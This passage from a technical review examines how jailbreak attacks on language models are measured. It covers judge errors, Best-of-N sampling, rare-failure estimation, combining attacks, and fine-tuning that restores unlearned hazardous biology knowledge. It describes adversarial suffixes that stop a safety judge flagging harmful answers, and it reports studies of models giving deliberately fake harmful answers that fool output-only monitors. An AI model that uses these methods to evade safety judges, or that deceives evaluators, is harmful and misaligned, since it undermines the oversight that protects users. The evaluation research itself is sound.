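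The paper is unclear about how often StrongREJECT was wrong. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but gives the percentages the other way round, as 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm. If so, only 22% of the flagged answers were harmful. This is an average over an uneven mixture of attacks and models, so it isn't StrongREJECT's precision for any one of them.

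### Success by accumulated mistakes

Of the attacks in the audit, Best-of-N suffered most from correction. It makes random changes to the characters of a request, draws up to 10,000 answers and counts as successful if the judge flags one. It doesn't need to optimise anything to benefit from a judge's errors. If a judge wrongly flags a share $\varepsilon$ of harmless answers, independently, the chance of at least one false alarm in $N$ answers is

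$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With one false alarm per 10,000 answers and 10,000 attempts, a perfectly safe model fails 63% of the time.

The audit's researchers corrected each attack's success rate for judge error, multiplying it by the judge's precision on that attack's answers. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. The correction suits an evaluator who stops at the first flagged answer. It is too severe for one who collects several, because the attack succeeds if any of them is actually harmful. If each of ten flagged answers had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 92% chance that at least one was. The real figure would be lower because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on similar answers. The researchers themselves recommend collecting several flagged answers per request.

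Gao recommends the same correction and points out that it ignores missed harm. When each request has a single answer, the full relation is

$$\text{true rate}=\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The correction factor for HarmBench's judge is 0.86, close to the 0.84 that precision alone would give. For one of Gao's small judges, which has a precision of 94% and a recall of 17%, the factor is 5.4.

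However, a judge's precision falls when harmful answers become rarer, and it also depends on what the harmless answers look like. In Gao's test, HarmBench's judge flagged 16% of harmless answers. If it did so everywhere, the success rates measured with it could never be much below 16%. Yet the measured rate was 2% for GCG with the usual opening on the model with circuit breakers. The judge evidently makes few mistakes when an attack fails in an obvious way and more when the answers are borderline. An objective that produces more borderline answers will therefore get more false successes from the same judge, so a precision measured on one attack can't safely be used to correct the results of another.

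### Harm that the judge overlooks

When a judge gives harmful answers low scores, the search also drops the prompts that produced them. Gao put a refusal sentence before harmful answers that the judges had correctly flagged, leaving the answers unchanged. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the three small judges' verdicts, but only 0.4% of those from HarmBench's judge. That low rate is reassuring for Geisler and colleagues' attack, which sometimes led models to refuse in the first few sentences and then answer anyway.

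Newer general-purpose judges vary as well. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight judges, and most judges' verdicts barely changed. The refusal reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but 0.4% of Claude's. Telling GPT-4o mini to ignore tone cut its error to about a tenth.

Other gaps are common to many judges. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used seven judges to score four models' answers to 8,877 disguised Chinese requests. No judge had both the best recall and the fewest false alarms, and all seven missed more unsafe answers when the request was written as an acrostic. The reference labels came mostly from other models, and experts checked a sample, so an error shared by all the models could have gone unnoticed.

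HarmBench's judge held up less well when Gao attacked it directly. Gao used GCG to find 20 tokens that could be added after a harmful answer to stop the judge from flagging it. This worked on 21 of 30 answers that the judge had confidently flagged. An attacker who can only write prompts has less control, because the model under attack has to produce the text. But a search that maximises the judge's score favours the opposite error, since it rewards any answer that the judge wrongly flags.

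### Answers that only sound harmful

The model's own answers can also mislead the judge. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frontier models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle errors that make them useless. These answers fooled every output-only monitor tested. More capable models were better at writing them, and the tendency varied unpredictably even within a family of models.

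A judge-based attack rewards answers that convincingly look harmful as much as answers that are harmful. Once a prompt's answers get the judge's top score, no other prompt can score higher, so the search can stop there. If those answers only look harmful, as with prompt C in the earlier example, the evaluator overestimates the harm from that prompt and may miss a worse one.

Human labels don't necessarily solve this. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model complied, so they could label instructions as harmful even if they would never work. If the standard required working instructions, the judges' precision would be lower still. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the fakes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, and they checked the probes on questions with verifiable answers. An evaluator could add such a probe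 to the attack objective, but the search would then begin to optimise against the probe as well.

In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models to fail in this way, by preferring useless answers over harmful ones if an attack gets past the refusal. One example answer explains how to send hate mail with invisible stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. Four judges, including HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, rated it harmful, but a human did not. Attacks on a small Qwen model with this training produced usable harmful content less often. Maximising a judge's score would be a poor way to test such a model, because the training is designed to make the highest-scoring answers harmless.

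### Would more or better judges help?

Evaluators can reduce this problem by using one judge to guide the search and others to confirm the results. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a fast scorer guides the attack, and a success counts only if at least four of five models from different companies confirm it. The judges on such a panel have to be similarly strict. The study's previous panel had three judges, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it was given, so a single vote decided the verdict.

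Agreement among judges is still weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously about the answers to some requests but consistently disagreed with the human labels. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%. Some of these apparent mistakes may be labelling errors, since a wrong label makes every competent judge look wrong. The four judges were also specialised safety models, so a panel of frontier models might share fewer mistakes.

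A stronger judge isn't always safer either. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) describes a search, outside the field of safety, that maximised a judge's score and found a bug that the more expensive of two judges approved. When that judge attempted the task itself, it succeeded in only one of three attempts and made similar mistakes, whereas the cheaper judge succeeded every time. Similarly, a judge that lacks the knowledge to check a chemical procedure can't tell a working one from a convincing fake.

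### Are the gains real?

To test Geisler and colleagues' results against these error rates, we can calculate how inaccurate the judge would have to be for the gains to disappear. On Llama 3, GCG's success rate rose from 35% with the old objective to 73% with the new one. If the judge missed harmful responses at the same low rate with both objectives, the gain disappears only if its precision with the new objective was less than 48% of its precision with the old one. For example, if 80% of the successes counted with the old objective were real, no more than 38% of those counted with the new one could be. The threshold is 57% for Llama 2 and 91% for Vicuna, so a slight drop in precision would erase the gain on Vicuna. On the model with circuit breakers, the judge counted 4 successes with the old objective and 46 with the new one. Even if all 4 were real, 42 of the 46 would have to be false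 to cancel the improvement.

Precision could fall by half, given how many flagged answers people rejected in the audit. The old successes aren't a clean baseline either, because Zhu and colleagues found, when they labelled answers by hand, that judges had accepted many incomplete and off-topic answers to attacks that used the usual opening. Removing false successes from both columns could shrink or enlarge the gain.

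*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human ratings of how harmful flagged answers were didn't clearly rise as the attacks progressed. But the sample contained only flagged answers, so this result doesn't rule out that the attacks made such answers more frequent. An increase in frequency would fit Beyer and colleagues' finding that REINFORCE-GCG mainly reduced refusals.

Geisler and colleagues say they saw no systematic problems with the judge and print randomly chosen successes as evidence. One is an answer to a request about downloading pirated files, but the printed lines contain advice to stick to legal content. A few examples aren't enough to estimate the judge's error rate, and the paper reports no human labels.

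The evidence that maximising a judge's score raises attack success is fairly strong. Success rose with two searches on five models, and with PGD it rose under a judge that the search hadn't used. The size of the increase is much less certain, especially for GCG, where the attack optimised the score of the same judge that evaluated it. The 73% for Llama 3 is a lower bound on the model's worst case only to the extent that people would agree with the judge about the answers it counted as successes. A blind comparison would settle most of this uncertainty. Readers would label random samples of answers from both objectives without knowing which objective had produced each answer. The samples would include answers that the judge had rejected, so that its misses could be counted too.

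## Does the estimate concern the typical answer or the rare one?

A language model may refuse a prompt fifty times and comply on the fifty-first. To describe such a prompt with one number, an evaluator has to choose a statistic. Let $y_1,\dots,y_k$ be independent answers to the prompt, and let $p$ be the probability that any one of them is harmful. Evaluators commonly use one of four statistics:

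- the harm of the greedy answer;
- the mean harm over all possible answers, $\mathbb{E}[h(y)]$, which is the quantity inside $W$ (for yes-or-no harm, simply $p$);
- the probability of at least one harmful answer in $k$ tries, $1-(1-p)^k$;
- the expected harm of the most severe of $k$ answers, $\mathbb{E}[\max_i h(y_i)]$.

*Aya Model* (2024), which introduced a multilingual language model, reports the last two for toxic text and notes that both rise with $k$. A success rate over many tries therefore means little unless the number of tries is also given.

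The four prompts from the opening example had true probabilities of harm between 2% and 30%. Repeated sampling brings them much closer together.

| Prompt | 1 answer | 10 answers | 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| B | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| C | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| D | 30% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

D is 15 times as likely as A to cause harm with one answer, but only about 1.6 times as likely with 50. With 50 answers, an attacker whose objective wrongly favoured B or C would do almost as well as one who found D, so a test with many answers per prompt can hide large differences between objectives.

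The order of the four prompts is the same for any number of tries $k$, because $1-(1-p)^k$ always rises with $p$. For a single request and yes-or-no harm, the prompt with the highest mean is therefore always the best choice. With graded harm, the best choice can depend on the number of tries. Suppose every answer to one prompt has a harm of 0.5, while 10% of answers to a second prompt have a harm of 1 and the rest have a harm of 0. The first prompt has the higher mean, 0.5 against 0.1, but the most severe of 50 answers averages 0.5 for the first prompt and 0.99 for the second.

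Averaging over requests can also reverse the ranking of two models. One model might give a harmful answer 2% of the time on every request, while another always complies with one request in ten and never with the others. With one answer per request, the attack success rates are 2% and 10%. With 50 answers per request, counting a success if any answer is harmful, they are 64% and 10%.

### What the greedy answer misses

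Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The model seemed to have forgotten them when it was decoded greedily, but its sampled answers still contained the knowledge. For each question, the researchers calculated an upper confidence bound, which is the highest leak probability compatible with the number of leaks they saw. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, for example, the bound at 95% confidence is about 0.3%. The bound was above 10% for 38% of the questions. Three other models, tested with harmful requests, also looked robust under greedy decoding but not under sampling.

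Greedy answers aren't always safer than sampled ones, though. On another forgetting benchmark, Scholten and colleagues found that the greedy score matched the mean for two of the training methods they tested. In Beyer and colleagues' attack experiments, 16.4% of greedy answers and 14.1% of single sampled answers were harmful, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaged over many requests, the greedy answer can be a fair substitute for one random answer. But it doesn't show how much the sampled answers vary. On one question, Scholten and colleagues found models with identical greedy scores but very different sampled answers.

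*Leak@k* (2025) criticises Scholten and colleagues for averaging leakage over single answers rather than measuring how it grows over repeated attempts. The criticism matters most for averages over many questions. The leak rate $p$ for one question is easy to convert into the chance of at least one leak in $k$ attempts, $1-(1-p)^k$, but an average rate over a benchmark isn't, as the two imaginary models show.

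The gap between a model's typical answer and its rare ones can be very large even without a jailbreak. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plain harmful requests and counted how many led to a harmful answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
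| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may be false alarms, which also accumulate over 10,000 answers. Still, the rates for a single greedy answer, 1.6% for Llama 3.1 and 1.0% for Phi-4, don't show how much the two models differ in the tail.

### Spending compute on answers instead of prompts

Sampling more answers takes much less compute than searching for a better prompt. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one GCG step against Llama 3.1 8B uses about as much compute as generating 92 answers of 256 tokens, yet the standard attack takes hundreds of steps and then generates one answer. Using the prompts saved from every step, they compared ways of dividing the same compute between steps and answers. Shifting some of it to sampling raised attack success by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling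 also made it possible to match the harm of the standard attack with up to 100 times less compute, usually by drawing 100 to 200 answers.

This gain comes partly from a more lenient criterion, since any one of the answers can now count as a success. Whether the criterion is fair depends on the threat model. Someone running an open model can sample thousands of answers unnoticed, but a chatbot provider may block a user who keeps repeating a refused request.

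The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Under GCG, with one answer per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 32%. With 50 answers per request, the rates were 73% for Gemma and 65% for Llama. The reversal remained after Beyer and colleagues corrected for the judge's false alarms, with Gemma at 20% and Llama at 25% for one answer, and 70% and 62% for 50. The correction for 50 answers is small because most successful runs contained several flagged answers, though the judge may have made the same mistake on each of them.

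The reversal doesn't hold for every attack. Gemma looked safer than Llama under BEAST and less safe under PAIR, whether with one answer or 50. The comparison also used only 100 requests, so a gap of seven or eight points could be partly due to chance.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random changes to a request's letters with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM was more successful with one try, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 tries.

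Feng and colleagues also asked how well 100 tries per request predict the success rate after 1,000. The obvious method puts each request's observed success rate $p$ into $1-(1-p)^{1000}$ and averages the results. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries will never succeed. But if a request's true success rate is 0.5% per try, there is a 61% chance of seeing no success in 100 tries and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. The method's predictions missed the actual 1,000-try success rate by 12 percentage points on average.

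Their alternative assumes that success probabilities vary across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that resist $N$ tries then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-a}$, with $a$ estimated from the 100-try data. If 40% of requests resist 100 tries and $a$ is 0.4, about 16% will resist 1,000. This method reduced the average error to 1.7 points. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests.

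### An objective that pays off over many answers

An attacker who can draw many answers doesn't need a prompt that works reliably. Beyer and colleagues therefore tried an objective that doesn't reward any particular answer, only uncertainty about how the answer begins. It maximises the entropy of the first token,

$$-\sum_v P(v\mid x)\log P(v\mid x),$$

where $v$ runs over the permitted first tokens. Entropy is lowest when the model is certain of its first token and highest when all the permitted tokens are equally likely. A model that nearly always begins with a refusal would then begin in many other ways, some of which might lead to a harmful answer.

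They compared this objective with the usual affirmative prefix, using 250 steps of GCG for each. (The earlier comparison of Gemma and Llama matched compute relative to model size, so its figures differ.)

| Model | Prefix, 1 answer | Entropy, 1 answer | Prefix, 50 answers | Entropy, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 6% | 87% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 79% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover from compliant openings | 4% | 1% | 52% | 55% |
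| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 1% | 11% | 7% |

The entropy objective looks worse on every model when one answer is sampled, but does slightly better on two of them when 50 are sampled. On Llama 3.1, the prefix objective seems to have found prompts that worked fairly reliably on some requests, while the entropy objective found prompts that worked occasionally on more of them. Sampling 50 answers to the bare requests succeeded only 46% of the time on this model, so the search did help.

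The entropy objective also worked faster. After five steps on Llama 3.1, it succeeded on 64% of requests with 50 answers per request, compared with 46% for the prefix objective. Beyer and colleagues suggest starting with entropy and then switching to the prefix, much as attacks on image classifiers benefit from switching losses halfway.

The result on the specially trained Llama 2 surprised the researchers, who conjecture that the model learned to recover from only one kind of compliant opening, while the entropy objective produces many others. But the prefix objective reached 52% on the same model, so most of the increase comes from drawing 50 answers. The remaining three percentage points are three requests.

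Both objectives did poorly against circuit breakers, and entropy did worse, probably because this defence mostly acts after the first token.

### When the evaluator sees no failures

Drawing more answers becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If an evaluator sees no failures in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. The true rate could still be 0.11%, or about 1,100 failures in a million uses.

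A standard remedy is importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. If $q$ is the new distribution,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\!\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(y)\right].$$

Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, and the new distribution makes every harmful answer 100,000 times more likely. One answer in ten is then harmful, but each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is still one in a million.

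Angell and colleagues built their new distribution by shifting the model's internal activity away from refusal, using the direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. For example, 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the judge's errors carry over into the estimates. It can also miss harm if the altered model rarely fails in the ways the original does.

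Reichherzer and colleagues create the failure-prone model differently. At every token, they compare the model's probabilities before and after safety fine-tuning, then push them in the opposite direction:

$$\log p_\alpha(v)=\log p_{\text{before}}(v)+\alpha\,\big[\log p_{\text{before}}(v)-\log p_{\text{after}}(v)\big]+\text{constant}.$$

Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha=0$ gives the original, and larger values make the suppressed failure more common. In one example, a Qwen model had learned to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. At $\alpha=4.5$, it made the insecure comparison in 124 of 1,024 answers. The researchers use the probabilities of those failures to work out how quickly the failure rate changes with $\alpha$, then extend that trend back to the real model as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

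Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured directly. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled answers, whereas direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The straight line is an observed pattern that the theory doesn't guarantee. Importance sampling on the same answers was more accurate for short expressions that fail in only one way, but it was sometimes far off on longer code with several kinds of failure.

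### When the rare thing is the prompt

These methods estimate the risk of a known prompt, but the dangerous prompt may itself be rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a random input from a specified distribution causes a given output when the rate is too low to measure by sampling. They used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input.

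Their models were small, with one to four layers, and the target output was always a single token. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose targets with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have found no examples of the target output.

Two of the four methods used importance sampling over inputs. One made individual input tokens more likely if they raised the target's logit. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, using gradients to help choose each token change, as GCG does. So an attack can become an estimator, as long as the evaluator can calculate how likely the original distribution was to produce each input.

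The other two methods record the model's internal activity or logits on ordinary inputs, without looking for a failing input. They then fit a distribution to these records and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. The better method splits each record into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them, which turns $n$ records into $n^2$ artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates overall, but it depends on finding failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search will find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. A method that doesn't need to find the failing input might therefore reveal the risk of failures that every attack misses. So far,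 researchers have tested such methods only in simple settings, and Wu and Hilton chose each input token independently, whereas the tokens in real text depend on one another.

Wu and Hilton's comparison also made the methods look better than they would be in use. Several methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a formula fitted to the true rates, which an evaluator wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced a score that can handle zeros and a new method that searches through internal activity instead of text. The new method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could do best because it tends to overestimate.

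*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only prompts and answers. The method keeps the most extreme prompts in a set, for example the top tenth, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats. At a tenth per round, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand. The researchers applied it to excessively long answers from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's tokens, and the estimates varied greatly with the choice of distribution. The researchers say the results allow comparisons between models but don't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

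*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using a new model to replay a representative sample of real conversations and counting how often it misbehaves. This estimates an average over users, and Eshra and colleagues note that the estimate loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start with the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ even among queries that have not yet produced it. The researchers use the ten highest to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries, which they call the worst-query risk. This resembles $W$, except that the maximum is over $n$ randomly drawn queries instead of every prompt an attacker could write.

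Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-b},$$

and the ten highest values determine the constants $C$ and $b$. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a risk above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has a risk above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, for a tenfold increase in $n$. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 1.8, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is a worst-query risk of about 1 in 60.

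Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed risks instead of only the highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

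Most of these tests used one fixed harmful sentence as an exact-string target. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. The average error there was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5.

The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that users don't adapt to the model's answers. The largest set of queries was at most a thousand times the size of the test set, while popular models receive billions of queries. The forecasts also depend on only ten values, so they are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

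Small differences in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to create jailbreaks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such gaps, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewrites with the highest estimates produced harmful answers in fewer tries.

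Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the rewrites to accurately predict the worst risk among the rest. They describe the rest as unseen queries, but a random split would put versions of the same request in both groups, which would make prediction easier.

An attacker who optimises a prompt breaks the main assumption behind all these forecasts. Ordinary users would almost never type a GCG suffix by chance, so a model's worst-query risk could stay near zero over a billion normal queries even if $W$ is close to 1. Jones and colleagues point out that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

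## How can an evaluator tell that an objective missed failures?

When an attack rarely succeeds, Uesato and colleagues suggest assuming that the model does have inputs that make it fail, then asking whether the evaluation would have found them. Evaluators can check this in several ways, but most of these checks are more informative about the search than about the objective.

### Sanity checks from image research

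The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues lists relations that should hold between attacks on an image classifier. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step. Success should rise with the size of the allowed change, and doubling the number of steps should find no further failures. Attacks that use gradients should rarely fail on an image that the classifier gets wrong when random noise is added. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. Allowing each pixel to change by half its range is already enough, because the attacker can then turn every image the same solid grey, and the classifier can only guess.

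A violation of these relations usually points to a weak search or a bug, but a bad objective can satisfy nearly all of them. In Robey and colleagues' three-class example, the attack reaches the highest possible cross-entropy, so doubling its steps changes nothing. It fails at every budget up to 1 and succeeds at larger ones, so its success rises with the budget and an unlimited attack succeeds. Yet at a budget of 0.8 it misses every error. Only random guessing exposes the problem, and only when errors are common enough. The guide recommends at least 10,000 random tries per picture, but if errors filled a millionth of the allowed region, 10,000 tries would have a 99% chance of missing them all.

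Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence can pass every item on their list, and that some of the strongest defences don't meet them all.

Schwinn and colleagues explain why the unlimited attack is a poor check for language models. An evaluator of image classifiers knows an input that is guaranteed to succeed, such as a picture of a dog in place of the cat. Most attacks on chatbots already place no limit on the text, yet automated ones still fall well short of 100% success, even against models without special defences. Nobody knows a prompt that is guaranteed to succeed, so when an attack fails, the evaluator still can't tell whether the objective missed failures or there were none to find.

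Schwinn and colleagues suggest that a developer train the model to withhold a secret key unless the prompt contains a particular trigger. An evaluator would then test whether an attack can extract the key. Like the tests with known answers on GPT-2, this guarantees that a solution exists. However, a single trigger may be much harder to find than a jailbreak, especially if the model's probabilities hardly change until the trigger is complete, so an attack that misses it could still be good at finding jailbreaks. Extracting the key shows only that the attack's search works.

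Bugs in the attack code can also make a model look robust. GCG and similar attacks edit tokens, but a chatbot's user sends text, which the system splits into tokens again, and some token sequences cannot result from any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolkit for testing language models, reports that older tools checked the attacker's tokens in isolation and overlooked merges with the surrounding text. Over 3,000 GCG runs, a stricter filter rejected 2% more candidates, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of these. Together with other corrections to token handling, the filter raised attack success by up to 28% with the same models, requests and algorithm. Many gains from new objectives are no larger than this, so a comparison of objectives means little unless both run in the same code.

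*AdversariaLLM* also allows a more direct check of the objective, because it scores the model's answers at every step of a search. Most tools score only the last prompt or the one with the best objective value. With scores for every step, the evaluator can see whether answers become more harmful as the objective improves. If they don't, the objective is a poor guide, as Zhu and colleagues found when lower losses reduced refusals but hardly increased the number of useful answers. This check depends on the judge and covers only the prompts that the search visited. An objective could track harm closely across those prompts and still lead the search away from the worst prompt.

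### Keeping the worst result from several attacks

AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds, and evaluators of language models can do the same. Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on case $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname*{mean}_x\,\max_a\, s_a(x)\ \ge\ \max_a\,\operatorname*{mean}_x\, s_a(x).$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the share of cases that at least one attack breaks, rather than the success rate of the best single attack, although they say the two are often very close for image classifiers.

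Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found a much larger gap for language models in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran two attacks with many settings on 100 HarmBench requests. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt in response to the target's answers. Bijection learning teaches the target a code and then sends the request in that code.

| Attack and model | Best single setting | At least one setting |
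|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral 7B | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 43% |

Maple and colleagues conclude that different settings break different requests, but their PAIR results are also close to what we would expect if each template succeeded independently. With one round of rewriting on Mistral, PAIR's three instruction templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If these successes were independent, at least one template would succeed on 49% of requests, and the observed figure was 48%. For Qwen3, the prediction was 68% and the result 66%. Running the best template three times might have done as well, because PAIR's prompts can differ from run to run. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much the variety of templates contributed.

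The study also varied an attack's settings while keeping its objective the same. Success rates alone don't show how many of the same requests two objectives break. GCG broke 35% of requests on Llama 3 with the usual opening as its objective and 73% with the judge's score, so the share broken by at least one of them could be anywhere from 73% to 100%. To find out whether a second objective adds anything, an evaluator should compare one run of each with two runs of the better one. Antoniou and colleagues made a similar comparison for image classifiers, holding the total number of steps fixed, and found that combining losses still helped.

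The number of tries matters because asking repeatedly can succeed without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2, and their stricter evaluator counted no successes. When they drew 100 answers to each request, it counted a success for half of the requests, although the answers included some incoherent or unrelated text. Someone who combined 100 failed attacks could get the same 50% without finding a useful prompt. Limiting the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests beat one that sets them in a fictional story by 32 percentage points. It lost by 50 points after the researchers limited both to five answers per request, though they also reduced how many separate searches the rewriting attack could run.

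Combining results across settings also accumulates the judge's false alarms, as Best-of-N does. The bijection attack on Llama 3.1 used 36 settings, with an average success rate of 2.7%. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 40, independently each time, it would report at least one success in 36 tries on 60% of requests, even for a safe model. That is more than the 43% observed. The judge's real errors can't have been spread this evenly, since some settings had no successes. But Nguyen and colleagues are right that evaluators should check the judge on the whole procedure, including the step that picks the best of many answers.

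Even a fair combination can miss the worst case if all its objectives share a weakness. In the earlier four-prompt example, keeping the most harmful of the three surrogates' choices gives 10%, far below the 30% for prompt D.

### Altering the model itself

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can attack it through its internal workings as well as through prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested whether attacks on the internal workings reveal weaknesses that prompts miss. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so the results don't depend on a judge of harmfulness.

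Five attacks searched for text to add to the questions. Six others altered the model, for example by disturbing its internal activity, removing some of its weights, or fine-tuning it briefly. The table shows the best version from four of the eight removal methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Removal method | Accuracy without attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
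| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only the prompt attacks would have thought that Representation Rerouting had removed the knowledge, but brief fine-tuning on biology papers brought most of it back. The fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. A model is unlikely to learn a subject from so little training, so it probably had the knowledge already rather than learning it from the papers.

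The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The researchers then used private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what an unfamiliar prompt attack might achieve, but the exceptions show that it isn't an upper bound.

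Fine-tuning on biology recovered the most knowledge of any tampering attack, but the success of pruning and of fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text tracked the success of prompt attacks, including the private ones, more closely. Che and colleagues also used four attacks to predict the worst result from other prompt attacks. The correlation was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks, which raised the variation explained from 59% to 69%. Some of this improvement may come from having more attacks to choose from.

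All 65 versions came from one base model, and most were snapshots from the same eight training runs, so they are far from 65 independent tests. A smaller experiment on jailbreaks used nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to outperform prompts. The researchers found no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of their own prompt attacks, but they did find one between the success of tampering and that of a private multi-turn attack.

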